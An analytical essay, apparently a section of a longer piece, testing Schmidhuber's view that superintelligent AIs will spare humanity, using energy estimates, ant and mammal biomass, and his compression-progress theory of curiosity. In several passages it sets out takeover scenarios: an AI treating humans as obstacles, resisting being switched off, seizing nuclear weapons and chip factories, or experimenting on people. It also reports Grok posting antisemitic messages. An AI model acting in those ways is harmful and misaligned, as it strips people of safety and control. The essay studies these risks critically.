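If Yudkowsky is right, Earth survives only if the AIs have some reason to keep it, such as concern for people or other living things, curiosity about them, or an agreement. But he dismisses the size of the solar system too quickly. Suppose an AI is willing to give up a fraction *v* of its resources to keep Earth alive, and doing so requires a fraction *c*. It will spare Earth if *v* is greater than *c*. When *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, very faint concern is enough, but the size of the solar system doesn't help if *v* is exactly zero.

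Yudkowsky answers that if people could make an AI care about them at all, they would not need a large solar system to survive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. That is true, but an AI that cares only slightly is more likely to make a small sacrifice than a large one, and engineers might be able to instil slight concern even if they failed to instil devotion. Yudkowsky doubts that they can do either. An AI with only a trace of interest in humanity might also keep just a good set of records, which would take fewer resources than a living planet.

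The price he quotes is also a minimum, because he treats the Sun as a point when it is more than 100 times as wide as Earth. For light from the Sun's whole disc to reach Earth, a simple gap in a sphere of collectors at Mercury's distance would have to take up about 14 millionths of the sphere. Most of the light coming through the gap would miss Earth, and more collectors further out could catch some of it. Without those outer collectors, Arnault's bill would rise from $77 to about $2.3 million, which he could still easily afford.

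### The period before departure

All these calculations are for AIs that already control the solar system. At the start of the expansion, they will control nothing in the asteroid belt, and almost every chip factory, mine, power station and launch pad will be on Earth. People own and use the existing machines that Schmidhuber expects the first capable robots to operate. Sparing Earth's resources at that stage would mean giving up nearly everything within the AIs' reach. The reassuring figure of one part in 2.2 billion would not apply until much later.

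AI's present demands are modest on this scale. According to the International Energy Agency, in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The agency projects 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year turns these totals into average power, which makes it possible to compare them with sunlight:

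| | Average power in watts |
|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 billion |
| All data centres, 2030 (projected) | 108 billion |
| The bodies of eight billion people | 800 billion |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 170,000 trillion |
| The Sun's total output | 380 trillion trillion |

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity demand from data centres grew by 17% that year, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. Extending that growth rate over decades would be a mistake. The agency's projection implies slower growth of about 14% a year until 2030, because grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips are in short supply. Each AI task also takes far less energy than it did a year earlier, although people are giving AIs more tasks and harder ones.

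AI companies already compete with households and other industries for electricity, and some communities are resisting new data centres. For now, people settle these disputes through prices, permits and elections. In Schmidhuber's scenario, AIs would eventually make such decisions while they still needed Earth's land and power.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how AI might transform physical industry, first by directing human workers and later through robot factories that run without them. As long as AIs need human workers, they have a reason not to harm people. Once robots do the work, that reason disappears, but the factories are still on Earth. Schmidhuber's scenario is most dangerous after AIs stop needing human workers and before they move into space, and nobody knows whether that period would last months or generations.

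The move to space could begin early. In February 2026, Elon Musk predicted that within five years there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth, because it would be cheaper to run there (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*). Musk has an interest in the idea because his company SpaceX sells the launches. Orbiting data centres would somewhat reduce the demand for land and grid power, but every satellite and rocket will have to come from Earth until there are factories in space.

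### Shade and heat

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for collecting the Sun's energy illustrates how fast industry could grow once established in space. Automated machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They use a tenth of the energy to throw material off the planet, and the rest is used for processing or lost. Half of the material becomes thin mirrors and other collectors, which orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam power back to the mines. Each batch takes five years to process, but each makes the next one larger. The machines use up the planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

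Six hours of the finished swarm's power could launch probes to more than 700 million galaxies. This assumes the probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and each carry a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself. With a 500-ton machine instead, the launches would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show what known physics allows, to sharpen the question of why no aliens have reached us. The 31-year figure is not a forecast, and the plan depends on a degree of automation that does not exist.

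The plan supports Schmidhuber in one respect. AIs could collect most of the Sun's energy without taking any material from Earth, since the swarm needs less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets. But Mercury orbits closer to the Sun than Earth, so the collectors would come between Earth and the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg do not discuss what would happen to Earth, but the effect can be roughly estimated from basic physics. The collectors would turn sunlight into useful work and eventually into heat, which they would give off as infrared radiation. If a complete swarm did this evenly in all directions, Earth might stay fairly warm but would be dark. Plants cannot grow on that kind of infrared, and nearly all human food depends on plants.

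Earth would also cool if the AIs sent the energy elsewhere. In the simplest model, its temperature in kelvins is proportional to the fourth root of the sunlight it receives, so losing 10% of that light would lower the average by about 7 °C, roughly the difference between an ice age and the present. There might be little warning, because a swarm that grew as Armstrong and Sandberg describe would block hardly any light for most of the three decades and then nearly all of it within a few years.

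Industry on Earth would have the opposite effect, because almost all the energy it uses ends up as heat. Today's energy use is far too small to warm the planet noticeably this way. AIs would have to use about 60 times as much energy as humanity does now, and more than 20,000 times as much as data centres do, to add 1% to the heat Earth absorbs from the Sun. On the same model, that would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. Self-replicating factories might use that much energy if they multiplied on Earth before leaving. Schmidhuber could fairly reply that space has more energy and more room to shed heat, so sensible AIs would move their factories early. That would shorten the period of danger, but the AIs would still have to build the first factories on Earth.

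Some AIs may also never leave. When Schmidhuber said that those that stay "won't have an impact", he was talking about the future of the cosmos. On Earth, a few superintelligent AIs could still be more powerful than any government. He has good grounds for thinking that AIs have more to gain in space than on Earth, but Earth's safety would depend on which AIs stay and what they want.

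## The outcome in which AIs ignore humans as humans ignore ants

Schmidhuber expects any AIs that stay on Earth to find humans too uninteresting to harm. In a 2017 BCG interview, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that beings pay attention mostly to those they can work with or compete against, which for superintelligent AIs means one another. He compared humans to ants, which people don't kill just for being less intelligent. As evidence, he said that all the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as all the humans.

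In *Jürgen Schmidhuber on the robot future*, Oltermann (2017) interviewed Schmidhuber for the Guardian that April, and the headline quoted his prediction that AIs will "pay as much attention to us as we do to ants". According to Teslarati, Schmidhuber also talked to Elon Musk for hours to calm Musk's fears, telling him that AIs would at some point lose interest in humans.

A few years later, in SRF's *Die Menschheit ist bloss Steigbügelhalter für etwas Grösseres*, the interviewer asked when AIs would replace people and whether that would be bad. Schmidhuber replied that nobody wants to replace people, and that humans did not replace the ants, which still far outnumber them. But he added that humans now drive history and ants do not. The comparison supports his forecast of human irrelevance, because ants have no say in human affairs, and his lack of alarm about extinction, because ants are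 doing well.

AIs that are indifferent to humans could still harm them by accident. AIs would also have a motive to attack if humans gave them more trouble than ants give people.

### How much the ants weigh

The claim about weight comes from *Journey to the Ants*, a 1994 book by the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson. They started from an older estimate that a million trillion insects are alive at once, and assumed that 1% of them are ants weighing 1 to 5 milligrams each. In 2014, the BBC's *Are all the ants as heavy as all the humans?* found that the claim fails on the biologists' own figures. Ten thousand trillion ants at 4 milligrams each weigh 40 billion kilograms, while the world's people over 15 weighed 332 billion. Francis Ratnieks, a bee specialist at the University of Sussex, told the BBC that ants outweighed humans until roughly the time of American independence.

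The older estimate was shaky because it extrapolated from insects in south-eastern England to all the land on Earth. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) used ant counts from 489 studies. Multiplying the average number of ants per square metre of leaf litter in each type of landscape, such as tropical forest or savanna, by the area that landscape covers gave about 3 quadrillion ants on the ground. Adding the ants in trees and the workers that stay in the nest brought the total to about 20 quadrillion, or 2.5 million for every person. These ants contain 12 million tonnes of carbon, about a fifth of humanity's 60 million.

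Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, call that figure "almost certainly rather conservative", partly because it leaves out ants that live in the soil. A survey that included them found around 1,000 ants per square metre in tropical forests, compared with Schultheiss and colleagues' 28 to 58. But researchers probably prefer to count ants in undisturbed places, and people have altered more than half of the world's ice-free land, so the true number could also be lower.

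*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, a later paper, estimates that all land arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, contain about 150 million tonnes of carbon, with wide uncertainty. Ants would have to make up 40% of that to match humans in biomass, which is unlikely given that Schultheiss and colleagues' figure implies 8%. On the best current evidence, Schmidhuber's claim is therefore about five times too high. The error does little to weaken his argument, because there are 20 quadrillion ants and they are clearly not dying out.

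### Why humans are not like ants

A more serious problem with the analogy is that humans are a single species and ants are not. Biologists have named more than 15,700 species and subspecies of ants, and many could vanish without making much difference to the total. The survival of ants in general is more like the survival of mammals in general, which could continue even if humans died out.

Ants are also unusually easy to live beside. A colony fits under a paving stone and can feed on crumbs, and its queen can replace thousands of lost workers. Humans usually have one child at a time, and each child takes well over a decade to grow up. Humans also need fresh water, a fairly narrow range of temperatures and a lot of land. Livestock alone occupy over a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*.

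Humans and ants also need many of the same conditions to survive, so when people keep the air breathable and the soil fertile for themselves, they do so for ants too, even without thinking about them. Ants have never had to live alongside a dominant species that could survive without the biosphere. An AI that runs on electricity needs neither breathable air nor fertile soil, and Schmidhuber himself has pointed out that oxygen makes robots rust.

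Even so, ants do worse where people take over. *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants* (2022) reports that traps in urban green spaces caught about a sixth as many ants as traps in savannas, though some of that difference may come from climate. It also warns that insect numbers are falling worldwide because of habitat destruction, chemicals, invasive species and climate change.

Stephen Hawking used ants to argue the opposite of what Schmidhuber argues. In a 2015 question-and-answer session published by the Future of Life Institute, he said the real risk with AI was competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may not hate ants, he said, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes the same point from his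 last book.

Both men are right about ants, because the dam drowns one anthill while countless others survive elsewhere. But all humans live on one planet, so a large enough project could destroy every human settlement at once.

### What human expansion did to large animals

Large mammals are a better guide than ants to what might happen to humans because, like humans, they breed slowly and need a lot of space. Ritchie (2021) reports that more than 178 large mammal species died out as humans spread. Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years.

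The later part of that decline is better documented. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) describes a reconstruction of the weight of all mammals since 1850. Combining the two sources gives this picture, in millions of tonnes of living animals:

| | Wild land mammals | Humans and domesticated mammals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | almost none |
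| 1850 | 70 | 200 |
| Today | 20 | 1,100 |

In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all 5,000 species of wild land mammals do now. The oldest figures are rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes people for quoting them without mentioning the uncertainty. Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) reports only that the total weight of wild mammals, including those in the sea, has "more than halved" since 1850, while the Weizmann Institute gives a decline of 70%.

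Most of this happened without anyone wanting to get rid of the animals. In Kenya's rangelands, numbers of 18 common wild species fell by an average of 68% between 1977 and 2016, while sheep and goats increased by 76%, according to *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya*. That is an average loss of only about 3% a year. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the larger mammals now living at 73 sites in the Caatinga, a dry forest region of Brazil, with those that would once have lived there. On average, the sites had lost 77% of the combined weight of these mammals, and the biggest species had declined most.

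Whales are a difficult case for Schmidhuber's argument. They are very unlike people, live where people don't and compete with them for little, so by his reasoning humans should have left them alone. But industrial hunting is the main reason that the total weight of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million today. Whalers did not need to see whales as partners or rivals to want their oil and meat. An AI might likewise have no interest in human company and still want the land, water and power stations that people use.

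### Russell's gorillas

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers to compare humans with gorillas. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and Russell told the NZ Herald that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He calls this the gorilla problem and does not want humans to end up in the same position with superintelligent machines. He explained it again in December 2025 on The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

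The comparison doesn't require AIs to be better than people at everything. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet people still decide whether chimpanzees survive. He is answering the writer Kevin Kelly, who doubted that "smarter than a human" means anything, because intelligence has many dimensions.

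Gorillas still exist, so their case does not show that humans would die out. It better illustrates disempowerment, much of which Schmidhuber accepts because he sees no lasting way to control systems much smarter than people. Russell regards finding a way to keep control as the problem to solve. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) told senators that he had spent the past decade studying how people could keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

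The great apes also show that being interesting offers limited protection. People find gorillas and chimpanzees fascinating, partly because they are so like us, yet the International Union for Conservation of Nature classes every great ape species except our own as endangered or critically endangered. The people who clear their forests or hunt them usually want timber, farmland or meat. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022 and warns that the spread of hunting with guns threatens primates.

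### Why AIs might not ignore humans

People ignore ants only while the ants are harmless. When ants get into the kitchen, many people put down poison. Humans could do far more damage to an AI than ants can do to a household, so an AI might have good reason to pay attention to them.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes humans as obstacles to a very capable AI that has a goal conflicting with theirs and resists being switched off. Such an AI would pay attention to anyone able to stop it.

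Humans have thousands of nuclear weapons, which could destroy the power stations and chip factories that an AI on Earth would need. Schmidhuber often stresses how terrible these weapons are, but the danger they pose makes humans less like ants. He also says that beings should worry about others who want the same things and might fight them for those things. Humans and AIs would both want electricity, and humans could fight for it, so by his reasoning AIs should worry about humans.

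Unlike ants, which can't produce a rival to humanity, people who have built one superintelligence could probably build another with different goals. Schmidhuber says an AI will care most about other superintelligences. If so, it should also take an interest in the species that makes them.

An AI would not necessarily try to kill everyone. Humans, unlike ants, can threaten nuclear retaliation, which might protect them. The AI could instead take over the weapons and the chip factories, perhaps with little violence, and let people get on with their lives, though they could no longer challenge it. Its reasons for acting against humans would also weaken over time, because bombs on Earth would pose little threat to AIs spread across the solar system.

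### The species that survive

Schmidhuber's best reply is that most species, even of large, slow-breeding animals, have survived human expansion. *Circling the drain* counts slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over about 520 years. That is about 1% of known vertebrate species, although others must have disappeared unrecorded. A species goes extinct only when every member dies, and one that is merely in the way can often survive somewhere.

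Humans should be better at surviving than most species. They already live in deserts and in the Arctic, eat almost anything and can plan for trouble. But humanity could survive and still suffer enormous losses. If it shrank by 85%, as wild mammals have, about 1.2 billion people would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 1850. Wild mammals had tens of thousands of years to adjust to most of the change, but AIs might take over far more quickly.

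People have also begun to protect other species on purpose. They banned commercial hunting of great whales in 1986, and the whales have partly recovered. In the Caatinga, the sites with the most mammals left are in protected areas. In Zambia, areas where private investors or charities supported conservation had nearly seven times as much wild game per square kilometre as areas without it, according to *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks*. Even so, Zambia's national parks held 74% less large wildlife than the land could feed.

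These successes are good evidence that a powerful species can choose to spare weaker ones. But the whales and the Zambian antelope benefited because some people cared about them or found them valuable, so these cases don't support the claim that humans would be safe with AIs that ignored them. Conservation fits better with Schmidhuber's separate argument that AIs will take a scientific interest in humans.

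## The outcome in which AIs protect humans out of scientific curiosity

Schmidhuber's second reason for expecting people to be safe is that superintelligent AIs will be scientists who want to study us. In his 2017 interview with The Hindu, he said AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In 2024 he told the BBVA audience that AI scientists would want to know how they had emerged from "this weird thing that we call civilization".

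Neither answer mentions protection. He seems to have added that claim in an interview with Tim Scarfe released in January 2025. According to the show's description, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he argues that superintelligent AI scientists will be "motivated to protect life rather than harm it". getAbstract's summary of the interview attributes their fascination with life to the rich, partly understood data that living things provide. Both sources paraphrase him, so it is hard to tell how firmly he made the claim.

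This argument conflicts with the ant comparison, in which people are safe because AIs find them dull. An AI cannot be both fascinated and bored by people, yet according to the show's description, Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will protect life and that they will care more about one another.

### Fascination first, indifference later

Schmidhuber had already explained how the two could fit together in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, recorded in 2018. He said that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins, and want to understand both completely. "Once they understand it, they lose interest", he said, and other AIs would then become their most interesting sources of information. In the long run, he said, people would have "some sort of protection through lack of interest".

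The two claims are consistent if AIs are first curious about people and later lose interest. That order might also make people safer. Indifference is most dangerous before AIs leave Earth, when they would also have the most to learn about people. By the time they lost interest, they might have moved most of their industry into space.

But AIs' curiosity about humans might not last until they leave Earth. How soon it fades would depend on how fast they learn, while their departure would depend on how fast they could build mines, rockets and factories. Schmidhuber expects AIs to learn very quickly but robots to lag behind. If he is right on both points, AIs may well finish studying people before they are ready to leave.

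He could reply that some research on people can't be hurried. An AI that wanted to know how a childhood in one kind of school affects old age would have to wait about seventy years, however fast it could think. Whether AIs would wait that long depends on what drives them to investigate things, and Schmidhuber has a precise theory of curiosity.

### How compression progress works

Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. His theory treats understanding as a kind of data compression. Schmidhuber (2008) explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* that anyone who finds a pattern in data can record the data more briefly. A video of falling apples takes up a lot of space if a computer stores every pixel of every frame. A program that models gravity can predict most of each frame from earlier frames and store only the prediction errors.

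A curious machine of this kind has two main parts. The model learns to predict or compress everything the machine has observed so far. The controller chooses what the machine does next, and it receives a reward whenever the model improves. The reward is called compression progress, and it equals the number of bits saved, where a bit is a single 0 or 1:

reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

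*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) adds two rules for calculating the score. The machine has to test the old and new models on the same data, since otherwise an easier batch of data would look like progress. The number of bits should also include the length of the model itself, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by memorizing all the data without understanding it.

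Suppose an AI has a record of daily life in a village that takes up 1,000 bits. It notices that people sleep at night, which lets it compress the record to 700 bits. It then works out the market days and gets the record down to 600. In a third round of study it finds a minor custom, which saves another 10 bits, and in a fourth it finds nothing. For comparison, the AI studies 1,000 bits of pure noise, such as the static on an old television.

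| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of village record, in bits | 1,000 | 700 | 600 | 590 | 590 |
| Reward | | 300 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Size of noise record, in bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reward | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noise never gives any reward because it has no pattern to find. A camera in a dark room would soon give none either, because the machine could predict everything it was going to see. The machine gets its reward from data that it can't yet compress but can learn to.

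The AI loses interest in the village while 590 of its 1,000 bits remain unexplained. Some of those bits may be accidents that follow no rule, and others may follow rules the AI can't discover. The reward is zero in either case. Schmidhuber told Fridman that AIs lose interest in things once they understand them, but in his theory they also lose interest in things they have given up on understanding. People would therefore be safe only while the AI kept making progress in understanding them, however mysterious they remained.

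Schmidhuber's first curious machines, in 1990, received larger rewards for larger prediction errors, so they sought out whatever they could not predict. People might have kept such a machine busy for a very long time, but so would television static. In 1991 Schmidhuber sensibly began rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead. An AI built on this later principle would have less reason to keep watching people who were merely unpredictable.

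The formula also limits the total reward any fixed record can provide. The village gave 300 + 100 + 10 = 410 bits, which is its original size minus its final size. The intermediate sizes always cancel out, so 1,000 bits of data can never give more than 1,000 bits of reward, however long the AI studies them. To stay interesting forever, people would have to keep producing new data with new patterns.

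In practice, an AI would probably move on before the reward reached zero. Schmidhuber writes that a curious machine also gets bored when compressing one thing takes more effort than compressing others. After the second round, the AI can save only 10 more bits by studying the village. If it could save 50 by studying something else with the same effort, it would do that instead.

The theory describes one way to build a curious machine, and future AIs may not work this way. Even those that did would probably want other things too. In the 2010 version, a machine's total reward combines curiosity with what Schmidhuber calls external reward, such as pain from hitting a wall or success at a task a teacher has set. An AI could therefore find people interesting and still clear a city if it wanted the land enough.

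### Why a curious AI might keep people alive

The theory does give AIs a reason to protect what they study. The controller tries to maximize the total reward it can expect over the rest of its existence. Schmidhuber also advises against discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. An AI built this way wouldn't burn a library it had not read, because it would lose the progress it could have made by reading the books.

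The same would apply to people, as long as the AI expected to learn more from them alive than from using their land and energy for something else. Once AIs controlled the solar system, even a little remaining curiosity might be enough to save Earth, though not if the expected progress fell to zero.

An example in the 2010 paper clarifies the limits of this protection. An agent lives among red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent soon discovers that the best policy is to open the next unopened red box. It therefore has a reason to stop anyone from destroying the unopened red boxes, but no such reason to look after the ones it has already opened.

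An AI trained on much of what humanity has written would already know a great deal about people, but far less about things nobody has written down, such as how each cell in a living brain behaves. Scientists have studied mice for over a century and still have plenty of questions, which suggests that interest in a living thing can last a long time, at least among scientists of human ability.

### Records, samples and experiments

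Even an AI with plenty left to learn about people might not need to keep them alive, because it could continue learning from data it had already stored. The first principle of Schmidhuber's theory is to store everything. He calls data "holy" because they are the only basis for knowing anything about the world, and he notes that a machine can earn rewards either by gathering new data or by finding new patterns in data it already has.

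Schmidhuber's figures suggest how much space such an archive would need. He estimates that half of a human brain's capacity could store about 100,000 bits of sensory input per second over a lifetime of three billion seconds. That comes to 300 trillion bits, or about 38 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. The same record for eight billion people would need about 300 billion terabytes, which is enormous by today's standards but might be manageable for AIs that could turn asteroids into computers.

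Records would be especially good at satisfying curiosity about origins. At the BBVA event, Schmidhuber said that only specialists, the "AI historians", would care about details such as exactly when someone published an idea and how cheaper hardware affected what followed. Those historians could answer such questions from an archive, but most people alive in 2100 could not help them, just as most Londoners today could not help a historian of the steam engine.

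Living people could still be useful to a curious AI because records include only what someone thought to save. A record of what a woman did when she lost her job doesn't show what she would have done if she had kept it. A simulation might show both. But if the AI built the simulation from its own model of people, the simulation could repeat the model's errors, and the AI would need real people to check it. The AI might avoid this problem by copying brains in full detail, as in Schmidhuber's thought experiment about uploading. That could preserve human minds of a sort, but it would remove the scientific reason for keeping the bodies.

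An AI that wanted to study living people might not keep many of them. Since the eradication of smallpox, scientists have kept the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Small samples are also enough to answer many statistical questions. A random survey of 10,000 people can measure how common a habit is to within about one percentage point. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so surveying a hundred times as many people would make the result only ten times as precise.

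A sample of 10,000 people would lose most of what makes civilisation worth studying. It could not maintain several thousand languages, a world economy or a city the size of Tokyo, so an AI curious about those would need far more people. The number it kept would depend on what it wanted to study. A permanent reserve of 10,000 people would avoid extinction but would still count as an existential catastrophe by Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, because it is far below their threshold of a million.

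Scientists also experiment on what interests them, which may be the most disturbing problem with relying on their curiosity. Schmidhuber's machines choose actions that will produce data with new patterns, and extreme conditions often reveal patterns that ordinary life does not. A physiologist can learn a good deal about the human heart from someone sitting in a chair, but more from someone who is running, freezing or short of oxygen.

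Schmidhuber himself gave an example of the danger. When The Hindu asked whether AIs could learn morality, he compared them to children, whom adults allow to play and explore but punish when they burn ants with a lens. The child is being curious, and it is the disapproving adult who protects the ants. Nobody would be in a position to punish a superintelligence. Schmidhuber added that parents can't predict or prove that their children will always do the right thing, especially if the children are smarter than they are.

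Some research depends on leaving the subject alone. A biologist who wants to know how wild chimpanzees behave has to avoid disturbing them, and an archaeologist tries not to damage a site. An AI studying how free people live would have to let them live freely, but it could just as easily study how people behave in a famine. Under the theory, the reward for either kind of knowledge depends only on the number of bits saved, so the AI gains nothing extra by being kind.

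### Whether human culture would stay interesting

The most promising reply to the problem of boredom is that people keep adding to their record. They write songs, start religions, invent games and fall out with each other in new ways. Suppose the village in the example adds 1,000 bits to its record every year, and 20 of them are compressible in some way the AI had not seen before. The AI would then receive 20 bits of reward a year for as long as the village lasted, which would give it a reason to keep the people there alive.

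The new material would have to contain new patterns, though. Schmidhuber explains this with music. A listener has nothing more to learn from a song after hearing it ten times in a row, and may find a very strange piece too irregular to follow. The best choice is an unfamiliar song with a pattern the listener can soon pick up. A superintelligence that had worked out how people write love songs could find new ones as dull as a song it had already heard many times.

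People would also have to compete with the AIs' own culture. *Formal Theory of Fun & Creativity*, an abstract for a talk (Schmidhuber, 2010), describes how a curious agent with no outside reward invents increasingly complex behaviour that is surprising for a time but "eventually boring". An AI like this can find novelty without watching people, and a society of such AIs would produce far more of it, probably at a level better suited to their abilities.

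Humans could survive losing that competition. Most people pay no attention to Icelandic poetry, but they don't try to stop anyone from writing it. Human culture could interest a few AI specialists even if most AIs ignored it. But those specialists would need enough influence to stop the others from using Earth for something else, and people who want to protect gorillas have often lacked that kind of influence.

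A frightened or idle population may well produce less new art and science than a free one, so an AI that valued human creativity would have a reason to make people comfortable and leave them free. But historians find wars at least as absorbing as periods of peace. If human life became pleasant and repetitive, an AI that cared only about new patterns might decide to disrupt it.

### Musk's plan and Alexander's reply

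Elon Musk made a similar argument in 2023, when he was starting an AI company, xAI. In April, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. When he presented the company in July, he said the safest approach was to build a maximally curious, truth-seeking AI instead of programming morality into it directly.

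The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered him that month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*. Alexander liked the idea of giving an AI curiosity instead of one group's moral code, but he had two objections. Developers can't reliably give an AI any particular goal, so they could not be sure of making it curious. If they did succeed, the result would probably be bad for people. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. Researchers have occasionally built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, he added, but they returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

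Alexander's first objection is less of a problem for Schmidhuber than for Musk. Musk wanted engineers to build curiosity into the machine, whereas Schmidhuber thinks a good enough problem solver will develop it anyway. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that such a machine would discover, while solving problems, that "it is good to be curious". This is plausible, since knowledge is useful for almost any goal.

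Curiosity offers people much less protection if an AI studies them only because the knowledge is useful. The AI would stop when the knowledge was no longer useful, and it might use what it had learned against them, as generals do when they study enemy armies. To protect people, an AI would have to value knowledge about them for its own sake, which again raises the problem of how to give it that goal. Schmidhuber builds curiosity into his machines as a reward in itself, but he can't assume that everyone else will.

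Alexander's second objection applies even more strongly to Schmidhuber than to Musk, who at least hoped that people would remain interesting. Schmidhuber predicts that they won't, for reasons that follow from his theory.

Musk's plan has had little visible effect on how xAI makes its systems safe. The company kept its mission of understanding the universe when it released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. Grok is a language model, like its competitors, and xAI steers it partly with written instructions. In July 2025, after a change to those instructions, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and the company apologized. The incident supports Alexander's point that developers can't reliably give an AI the character they want, although it didn't involve superintelligence.

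xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 relied on more conventional measures, such as making Grok refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction and testing it for honesty. Musk himself had not given up on the idea. In late 2025 he was still naming curiosity, along with truth and beauty, as one of the most important qualities for an AI to have. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether curious agents preserve what they study. The 1990s experiments that Schmidhuber describes showed instead that agents rewarded for learning explored better than agents that moved at random, and that curiosity could also help them reach other goals sooner. A first test of his claim about protection would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could put a curious agent in a simulated world with creatures that kept inventing new behaviour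 but died if the agent handled them roughly, and count how many were still alive once the agent had stopped earning rewards for learning.

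## The outcome in which humans live well without power

If AIs left humans alone or kept them safe, people would still need something to do and some way to pay for food. At the BBVA event in 2024, a twelve-year-old named Diego asked how AI would affect jobs and what he should study. Schmidhuber told him not to neglect his hands, because no robot could yet come to a house and fix the wiring. But he expects robots to eventually learn everything that only humans can do now. He thinks the work left for people will be dealing with other people.

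Schmidhuber uses the term "luxury jobs" for work that humanity doesn't need to survive. He estimates that less than a tenth of the population could do all the necessary work, such as growing food and building and heating houses. Almost everyone else, including journalists, already has a luxury job, and people keep inventing more of them. Forty years ago, nobody foresaw that young people would earn a living making YouTube videos. Schmidhuber doesn't think people will mind that smarter beings "do their own thing", because humans will go on doing "the human thing".

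His evidence comes from industrial robots. Car factories that once had hundreds of workers on the assembly line ended up with hundreds of robots and perhaps three people checking on them, yet countries with many robots have low unemployment. In 2017 he gave The Hindu the examples of Japan, South Korea and Germany. This record is encouraging about machines that do a few tasks, since the workers they displace can move to tasks that machines can't do. It is much weaker evidence about the machines he forecasts, which can do everything.

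It is also unclear where the money for luxury jobs would come from. If villagers sing, cook and coach for one another while machines owned by outsiders grow all their food, the money they pay each other stays in the village, but the money they spend on food leaves it. The villagers will eventually run out of money unless they sell songs to outsiders, own some of the machines, or receive money that a government raises by taxing the machines. Schmidhuber touched on the last possibility in 2017, when he mentioned a Swiss referendum on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. He said that 30% had voted for it (the actual figure was 23%) and guessed that support might reach 55% in another 20 years.

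### Moravec's retired humanity

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already given a fuller answer. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would support their ageing parents for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes as the parents faded away. In *Robot* (1999), he worked out how people would live in the meantime. He expected robots to match human intelligence by about 2040 and fully automated companies to push people out of every industry. Governments would tax the companies and pay everyone a pension. Since the American pension system already moves money from workers to the retired, Moravec suggested gradually lowering the retirement age until it reached birth.

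Moravec's retirees have no jobs but keep some power, because they vote to tax the robot companies and make the laws those companies must obey. Schmidhuber can't easily rely on this arrangement, since he doubts that humans can control much smarter machines for long, and retirees without control can't make the companies pay taxes.

### Why wages could survive while labour's share does not

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, has modelled an economy in which machines can do all work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that developers achieve artificial general intelligence and that the total amount of computing keeps growing without limit. He defines artificial general intelligence as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing, including physical work, which computers would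 do by controlling machines.

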